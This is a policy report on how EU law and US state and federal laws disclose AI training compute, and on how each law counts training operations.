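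A member of the public could try to get a figure under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. It gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the Commission, including those received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

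The right covers only documents the Commission holds, so it does not cover a compute total in a provider's own files until the AI Office has requested and received it. Requesting notifications is more realistic, since providers send them without being asked, but they may give a forecast or omit the exact total.

Article 4 of the regulation requires the Commission to refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Before releasing a company's document, the Commission has to consult the company unless it is already clear whether the document can be disclosed.

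An applicant for compute figures would therefore probably have to show that the public interest favors disclosure. Researchers could argue that the law itself uses compute and that many policies rest on estimates of it. The provider could reply that the AI Office already has the figure and can supervise the provider without publishing it. EU courts have also allowed the Commission to presume that whole categories of documents are confidential, such as those in cartel and merger files. They might extend that approach to AI supervision, and an applicant would then have to rebut the presumption before arguing for the release of a particular figure.

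Training figures may become easier to obtain over time. A company's interest in hiding the size of a training run weakens as the model becomes obsolete, and the regulation allows the Commission to refuse access only for as long as the content justifies it. The Commission must also consider releasing part of a document when an exception covers only the rest. It might accept that disclosing an order of magnitude, or a total for a model several years old, would no longer harm the provider's commercial interests.

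### Enforcement from August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce providers' duties. The Commission says the AI Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers during that time. This suggests that the office received some information on the largest models, but the Commission doesn't specify whether it included compute. Companies also seem to have been selective about sharing information. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint in March that larger providers were hesitant to share it, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

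The Commission's powers to request information and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had come into force on 27 July. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so the compute provisions are unchanged.

The Omnibus may still have delayed some requests from national authorities. Under the Code, they ask for model documentation mainly to check high-risk AI systems that one company has built on another's model. Help Net Security reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until those rules apply, national authorities have little reason to ask the AI Office for compute figures.

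The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, but accounts give different dates. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2 December 2026) gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he was in a good position to know. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that, according to a spokesman, the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late for the requests Borak described and may be the date of a later confirmation.

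The Mondaq briefing describes two sets of requests. The first set concerned safety and security, independent evaluation, and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. These requests were for the summaries and for details of how the companies complied with EU copyright rules.

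Training compute is not among those topics. Borak reports that the requests covered how companies "train their models", which could include compute, but the Mondaq briefing suggests that this part was about training data. A compute figure might still have come up indirectly. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk, which for a large model involves estimating its compute. Mätzler also writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions under Article 55.

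Mätzler also reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, as opposed to a model. The Mondaq briefing treats requests to model providers differently, and under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested". A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

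If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, although testing what a model can do is a poor way to find out how much compute went into it. The Office may also have limited capacity for follow-up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

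Requests for information come before any formal proceedings, so a published finding against a provider would normally follow much later, if at all. The replies are subject to the confidentiality rules in Article 78. If a provider included its training compute in a reply, the public would probably see the figure only if the provider published it or an applicant obtained it under the access-to-documents law.

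## What US state laws make public about training scale

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover AI developers based on how much compute they use, but none requires developers to disclose the amount to the public or the state. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first duties under Illinois's SB 315 apply from 1 January 2027. The public can still learn a little about scale from these laws, because a company that publishes documents under them in effect acknowledges that it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

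All three states' laws use the same core template of definitions and thresholds, which California wrote, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

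Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps it took to follow its safety framework. Neither set of requirements includes training compute, so people tracking its growth can get only release dates from the reports.

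Large frontier developers must also publish their safety framework and review it at least once a year. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including cybersecurity, incident handling, and the developer's "thresholds" for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A company might use compute as one sign of capability, though the statute doesn't require this.

Some information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. Large frontier developers send it a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering them. Neither filing has to include a compute figure. The law requires a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which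 it defines as making the model available to a third party. A company can finish a very large training run and use the model only internally without publishing a report on it.

Developers may redact what they publish under the law where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require a compute figure, so a developer can leave it out without marking a redaction. If the law did require one, readers would at least see that a company had a figure and was withholding it.

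SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the developer's own framework. A company that volunteered a wrong compute total would break this rule only if the total was misleading about one of those subjects. Even then, the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

It is a little odd that lawmakers didn't ask for the amount of compute, because they used compute to decide who was at the frontier and, in one of their findings, called for legislation "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research". But the law is mainly about catastrophic risk, and for that purpose the public probably learns more from a summary of dangerous capabilities than from the size of the training run.

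### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The codified law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amending bill, which the Senate also publishes, repeats California's thresholds, report contents and redaction rules almost word for word. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, instead of California's 15 days, and will send the reports to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

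The amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed a test that would have revealed more about compute. The earlier version defined large developers by compute, and the amendment replaced that definition with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The public will therefore learn something about a company's revenue from New York's "large" label, but nothing about its training beyond the 10^26-operation threshold that applies to every frontier developer.

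New York, unlike California, requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that gives their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. They must renew the statement at least every two years, and the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the signing to 6 July, while *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) dates it to 7 July. The act also requires large frontier developers to register from January 2027 and renew every year. From January 2028, they must publish safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor annually,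 which no other state requires.

Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The summaries don't have to include compute figures.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
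| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Published by all frontier developers | Transparency report for each deployed frontier model | Same | Same |
| Published by large developers | Safety framework and risk summaries | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Sent confidentially to the state | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same |
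| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal requirements | Same | Same |
| Official public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training-compute figure required | No | No | No |

### What can be inferred without a figure

If a company publishes a framework as a large frontier developer, or appears on the New York or Illinois list, readers can infer that it has trained or begun training at least one model above 10^26 operations. This gives a lower bound on the company's largest run but no upper bound. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025), they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. The largest run of a company known only to be above the threshold could then be anywhere from 10^26 to about 5 × 10^27, a fiftyfold range.

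Readers also can't tie the inference to a particular model. California and New York cover a developer that has only started a run it intends to take past 10^26, so the run might be unfinished or abandoned. Illinois's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention intentions, so it is less clear whether a developer in the middle of its first large run counts. The date of a framework doesn't show when a company first crossed the threshold, because the company could publish it months or years later.

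Transparency reports come closer to providing a data point because each covers one model and gives its release date. If a developer stated that it was publishing a report because SB 53 classes the model as a frontier model, readers would know that a model released on that date had exceeded 10^26 operations. But the law lets developers put the required information in a larger document, such as the system card that many already release with new models. A system card that contains this information doesn't show that the model exceeded the threshold, since the company might publish the same information for a smaller model. A company that is unsure of its operation count may also comply to be safe.

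Counting the reports wouldn't show how many large training runs took place either, because each substantially modified version of a frontier model needs its own report. A developer that trains one model and then releases three such versions of it could produce four reports.

Readers can infer little from a missing report, because the developer may have stayed below the threshold, kept its model in-house, or failed to comply. In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to publish apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a training run above the threshold and less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a transparency report, but it has less incentive to do so.

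How much outsiders learn from knowing that a model crossed the 10^26-operation threshold depends on what they already know. For Grok 4 they would learn almost nothing, because even if Epoch's estimate were three times too high, the true figure would be about 1.7 × 10^26, still above the threshold. They would learn more about a model without a numerical estimate, like Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Knowing that a model crossed the threshold should become less informative as more models do so. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, the training compute of models above the threshold would differ by several orders of magnitude.

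### What companies have published under SB 53

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect. In the accompanying post, Anthropic said the framework covers how it assesses risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, uses tiers to evaluate what models can do, protects model weights, and responds to incidents. Anthropic gave no training-compute figure or range for any model in the post, but it did refer to "frontier AI developers like ourselves", which under SB 53 implies that it has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model or is on its way to doing so.

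OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The announcement lists similar risks, along with model reporting, security and outside expert input, and also gives no compute figure. Compute does help determine the framework's scope. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI contrasts the document with its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

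This dependence on thresholds reveals less than it seems to, because OpenAI wrote the framework for both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. A model could come under the framework by passing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without reaching California's. Unless OpenAI says which law applies to a given model, readers can safely infer only that it passed the lower threshold. Anthropic's framework raises a similar difficulty, since the company's *Voluntary Commitments* page says the framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

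Neither company has to disclose more than this. If SB 53 covers Google, Meta and xAI, it requires the same items from them, and any compute figure in their frameworks or transparency reports would be voluntary. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in their transparency reports. But the leading companies have been disclosing less about compute, so current practice gives them little reason to add it.

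### What the states could add

California's agencies are due to produce their first annual reports under SB 53 at the start of 2027. From 1 January, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature and the governor on the safety incidents it has reviewed, using anonymised and aggregated information. A developer's incident report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An annual summary of those reports could show that incidents were becoming more common, but not whether they involved larger models.

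By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider how easily developers can tell whether they are covered, and whether anyone else can verify it. When developers keep their compute totals secret, it is hard for outsiders to verify who meets a compute threshold.

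The department could recommend a different kind of definition, such as one based on what models can do. That might make the law easier to enforce, but if the definition no longer included compute, readers could not infer anything about training scale from a company's publishing as a frontier developer. If the definition kept compute and the threshold rose, they could infer a higher minimum for each company still covered. SB 53 gives the department no power to demand compute figures for its review, so it will probably depend on the same public estimates that others use.

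New York's law offers the clearest route to obtaining a compute figure. Its disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The statute's examples concern incidents, safety protocols and frameworks, but the list is explicitly open-ended. The office could plausibly ask each registered developer for the compute and release date of its largest model, or require it to publish a range. A developer might object that the size of a training run has too little to do with safety, but the law weakens that objection by using 10^26 operations to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate.

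From January 2028, New York's office must also publish an annual report, which can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Illinois's emergency management agency has a similar duty from January 2029. Either report could include compute totals if the agency had them, but both statutes prohibit including information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

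Illinois's audits may let an outsider see compute records earlier than that. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary to judge whether the developer complied with the law, and might need training records to establish which models exceeded 10^26 operations. The audit report must describe any material failures to comply, the developer's internal controls and the auditor's methods, but it doesn't have to state a compute total. The copies that the developer publishes and sends to the state are both redacted, so even officials might not see a total that the report included.

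Public-records requests are unlikely to fill the gap:

| | Filings exempt from public-records law | Filings not named in the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports, assessments of internal-use risk, whistleblower reports | Department of Technology's recommendations |
| New York | Incident reports, assessments of internal-use risk | Disclosure statements |
| Illinois | Incident reports, assessments of internal-use risk, unredacted audit reports, auditors' working papers, whistleblower reports | Disclosure statements |

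The documents in the right-hand column are easier to obtain, but the statutes don't require them to include compute figures. If New York added compute to its disclosure statement, a researcher could request the statement, but the developer would probably claim that the figure was a trade secret. A rule requiring publication would avoid that dispute.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

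The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to replace state AI laws with a single national standard, but as of December 2026 the state duties described above still stand. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts over the past year have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

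Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify such laws. The order also led to plans for a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI developers. Such a standard might displace the states' transparency reports or, in principle, add a compute figure to them.

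Little of this had happened by May 2026, when National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described Commerce's evaluation, the FTC statement and the disclosure proceeding as stalled. In July, the FTC voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state AI laws such as Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. The disclosure proceeding does not appear to have produced a federal standard.

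California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, and it lets developers follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. Illinois lets developers use a federal standard to comply with its whole Act if the standard is strict enough and includes independent audits. A federal framework could therefore replace Illinois's transparency reports even if Congress doesn't preempt the Act.

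The most likely vehicle for federal legislation has been the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, companies training frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that the earlier draft's preemption would also cover AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries.

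The FRONTIER Act covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A federal list of covered companies would therefore give the same lower bound on training scale as the state lists. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban might cover a New York rule requiring compute figures, depending on whether a court considered training scale part of risk transparency.

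Trahan has since proposed a weaker form of preemption, releasing a summary on 19 November of a version that would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. A state compute-reporting rule would be more likely to survive under this version, though someone would still have to decide whether publishing a compute figure counts as protection.

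Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and even a bill that passed quickly might not mention compute totals. OpenAI and Anthropic, which it would regulate, have already made proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says OpenAI's blueprint would write existing and pending state laws into federal law, and those laws require no compute figure. Anthropic's main proposals are for published safety frameworks, system cards and whistleblower protection, with flexible standards that apply only to the largest developers, and they don't include publishing training compute either.

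## How each law counts training operations

Laws that rely on training compute differ on which operations count towards it, so two developers could train identical models and honestly report different totals. The laws treat pre-training the same way but differ on the work around it, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate.

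BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 never took effect, but it shows how federal officials meant to count training operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include an annex on this. California's SB 53, which was the template for the New York and Illinois definitions, covers it in two sentences.

| Item | BIS proposal | Commission guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included | Included |
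| Fine-tuning | Included in "training", but perhaps as a separate run | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Same as fine-tuning | Not named, but within the general rule | Included by name |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Included unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Discarded runs | Not mentioned | Excluded if they only taught the developer something | Not mentioned |
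| Number precision | Integer and floating-point operations, no weighting | All operations equal | Integer and floating-point operations, no weighting |
| Models built from earlier models | Not mentioned | Compute behind the earlier weights included | Original run plus later modifications |

### Adding up the stages

In its Federal Register notice, BIS defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Its examples came from both pre-training and fine-tuning, and included reinforcement learning from human feedback. BIS specified that one multiply-accumulate computation, D = A × B + C, "should be counted as two operations". SB 53 has no such instruction. A developer that counted each one as a single operation would halve its total, but would depart from what BIS called industry convention.

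BIS required a company to report any "training run" above 10^26 operations, but did not explain whether pre-training a model and then fine-tuning it counted as one run, with the operations added together, or as two. If they counted as two, a company could split a large total into stages that each stayed under the threshold. A failed run above 10^26 would have triggered a report by itself, even if the company threw the model away.

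SB 53 is clearer on this point. In the text on AGORA, the compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the threshold as cumulative.

The European Commission starts from a recital of the AI Act, which lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They can leave out safety testing and other purely diagnostic work, research that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

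That broad definition applies only to models with systemic risk and to the test for identifying them. For other models, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" as training compute. For example, if a model used 7 × 10^24 FLOP to update its parameters and 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, its cumulative total of 9 × 10^24 would be below the EU threshold, so its training compute would be 7 × 10^24. A slightly larger model that crossed the threshold would also count the compute used to generate synthetic data. If providers use these definitions in their documentation, a dataset covering both groups would show a small artificial jump at 10^25 FLOP.

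### The Commission's two methods

The Commission lets providers estimate compute from hardware or from the model's architecture. The hardware method uses the formula C = N × L × H × U (chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation). If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. For example, take a run that used 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 40 days and then 30,000 for another 20 days. That is 1.4 million chip-days. At the Commission's peak speed for the H100 and 40% utilisation, the total is

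(1.4 × 10^6 days) × (86,400 seconds per day) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

If utilisation were really 50%, the total would be 6.0 × 10^25. For a mixture of chips, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

The architecture method counts the work the model's design requires:

C = number of full passes × operations per full pass

A full pass is one prediction and the backward step that follows it. Providers may approximate the count for some large dense language models as six operations per parameter per token.

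The methods can give different totals even when the developer has good records. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward step. The Commission excludes this recalculation, as does the architecture formula, but a hardware estimate may include it, depending on how the developer measures utilisation. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the number of operations per parameter per token by about a third, from roughly six to eight.

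In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using 23 estimates from Epoch AI and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer with its own logs should do better than outsiders using public information, but the comparison shows that the choice of method can matter. The study is one of six by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, released to inform how officials apply the Act. Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed that developers calculate both figures and use the geometric mean, which lies between them. The Commission instead lets providers choose the method and measures its 30% margin against the figure they report.

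If two developers each trained a model with exactly 10^26 FLOP, one could acceptably report as little as about 7.7 × 10^25 and the other as much as about 1.4 × 10^26, nearly twice the first figure. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch estimates, that difference equals four or five months of growth.

The Act doesn't explicitly require a compute figure in notifications, but under the Commission's guidelines, a notification triggered by the compute threshold should include the provider's estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider made it. Two significant figures suggest more precision than the margin of error supports, since a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could be from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. Providers should also make the first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, when they may not know how much reinforcement learning will follow.

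Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and critic of compute thresholds, argued in 2024 that existing policies failed to specify how to handle low-precision arithmetic and newer model designs. Erben and colleagues replied that the hardware method offers a consistent way to count operations for any design. They conceded that it can't separate operations that should be counted from those that shouldn't, and that it fails when a developer relies on a closed model running on someone else's hardware.

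The Commission has since told providers to count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could perform and report about twice as many operations with the same chips and running time.

Operations are still hard to count for newer designs. Erben and colleagues suggest that BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with simpler additions, could reduce the usual six operations per parameter per token to as little as 0.16. But they derived that figure from energy use rather than a count of operations, so it doesn't fit the Commission's rule well.

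### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate attempts and to update the model based on them. For models with systemic risk, the Commission's general rule appears to cover both uses. The narrower definition requires that compute contribute "directly" to a parameter update, and it is less clear whether generating an attempt does so.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and generating those games took far more compute than training on them. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A developer that counted only the training updates would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues argue for counting both, because the positions the program generated were useful mainly for training that version of it. The same counting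 problem arises with language models, though the split isn't necessarily as lopsided.

For a long time, training after pre-training used too little compute to change a total much. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that one form of fine-tuning added 1% to the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. But they report that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They say they probably wouldn't have expected such a large share a year earlier.

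One proposal would excuse developers from detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. This is sensible if officials only need to know whether a model is near a threshold. It is less helpful for measuring growth in training compute, because the untracked share could rise from almost nothing to nearly 20% without anyone recording the change.

When synthetic data isn't public, the Commission tells providers to count the compute used to generate every sample, including those they discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

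Discarded samples can account for much of the compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. If a model of the same size generates ten tokens for every one the developer keeps, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, more than three times as many as training on it. A developer that counted only the samples it kept would report a tenth of the generation compute.

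Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the Act's recital suggests counting it. They compare such data to a dataset written by people, which many developers could use, and note that an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced a given sample. For example, UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model answers and ratings, drew on 17 models, many of them closed.

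The Commission avoids part of this problem by excluding compute used to generate publicly accessible data. Counting should be manageable for private data that a developer generated with its own model. The objection is stronger if the developer used another company's closed model, because the developer may not know the model's size and would have to guess the compute. Oddly, the exclusion also means that a developer could apparently lower its total by publishing its synthetic dataset.

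### Models built from earlier models

Under the Commission's indicative rule, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't be expected to know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a legal threshold instead. The cut-off is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. In that case, a company modifying a model like Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

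The Commission treats later development by the original provider as part of the same model, even after release. A model's total can therefore keep rising, so an analyst needs the date of the figure as well as the release date. SB 53 also counts a developer's later modifications along with the original run. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself used, so a small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model probably isn't one.

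Disagreements over what to count are larger when developers combine models. If a developer assembled one model from ten others, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's guidelines would put the total at 10^26 FLOP or more. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models doesn't necessarily add to their capabilities. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this rule by hiding compute in many slightly smaller components.

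In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent, so a company's figure for a distilled model could be far lower than the compute it used to train a parent it kept in-house.

### One model under the different rules

Consider a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data:

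| Rule | What counts | Total | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, each stage a separate run | Largest stage only | 8 × 10^25 | Below |
| BIS, stages added together | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above |
| Commission, private synthetic data | All three | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above |
| Commission, public synthetic data | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above |
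| SB 53 | Pre-training and reinforcement learning, perhaps synthetic data | 1.1 or 1.2 × 10^26 | Above |

Under the BIS proposal, the company might not have had to report the model. In the EU, pre-training alone would put the model at eight times the EU threshold, and the 10^26 line has no special meaning.

California's SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, but that doesn't affect this model's status. It would if reinforcement learning had used only 1.5 × 10^25 operations, because the total would then be 9.5 × 10^25 without synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^26 with it. SB 53 lists what the total "shall include", which doesn't clearly rule out anything else, so a cautious developer might treat that model as covered while another could decide it wasn't.

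### The effect on a trend

Suppose the developer reports only pre-training compute in the first year, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, and gives 8 × 10^25 for this model. The next year, it trains a model with five times as much compute in every category and reports all three, for a total of 6 × 10^26. Reported compute grows by a factor of 7.5, although actual compute grew by a factor of five. If the developer had instead reported all three categories in the first year and only pre-training in the second, reported compute would have grown by a factor of only 3.3.

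Keeping the same definition doesn't entirely solve the problem. If pre-training stayed at 8 × 10^25 operations for a year while reinforcement learning grew from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, a series based on pre-training would show no growth, while the total of the two would grow to about 3.5 times its starting level. Both series would be accurate, but an analyst measuring how quickly developers are scaling up training needs the total.

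The Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, and California's definition comes up for review every year. A revision to either could change reported totals even if the number of training operations stayed the same.

Developers could prevent much of this confusion by reporting compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately. Neither SB 53 nor the Commission's guidelines requires that breakdown. The AI Office could still recalculate old and new totals on the same basis if providers document their assumptions in enough detail.

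## The EU public list of models with systemic risk

Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it current. Most models enter that class because their training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the list could become an official public record of which models pass that threshold. But the Commission doesn't appear to have published one as of December 2026, and a list that met only the legal minimum would reveal little about how fast training compute is growing.

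### The duty and its status

The Act sets no deadline for the first list and doesn't specify what each entry must contain, so the names of the models would probably be enough. The Commission could add each model's provider, dates or compute, but it has to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. That duty might sometimes justify leaving out a model. For example, a provider that notified the Commission months before release could reasonably argue that the model's existence was still a secret.

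The European Commission's page on Article 52, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, links to the Commission's guidelines but not to a list of models with systemic risk. In its answers to common questions, as they stood in April 2026, the Commission explained at length how a model enters the systemic-risk class but didn't mention a list. When it announced the start of enforcement in the summer, the Commission published a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on AI-generated content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a mid-November briefing by the AI Office to the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and recent technological developments, but doesn't mention a list of models.

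Failing to find a list doesn't prove there isn't one, since the European Commission may have posted it somewhere less obvious. If it hasn't published a list, a lack of notifications is probably not the reason, because the Commission called notification one of the "straightforward" duties and told providers to send theirs "without any further delay". It might still be considering providers' arguments for exemption, or deciding what to keep confidential.

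### What an entry would show

Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act sorts AI systems into several tiers of risk but general-purpose models into only two groups, those with and without systemic risk. A list based on this classification would treat GPT-4 and Grok 4 the same, even though their estimated compute differs roughly 24-fold.

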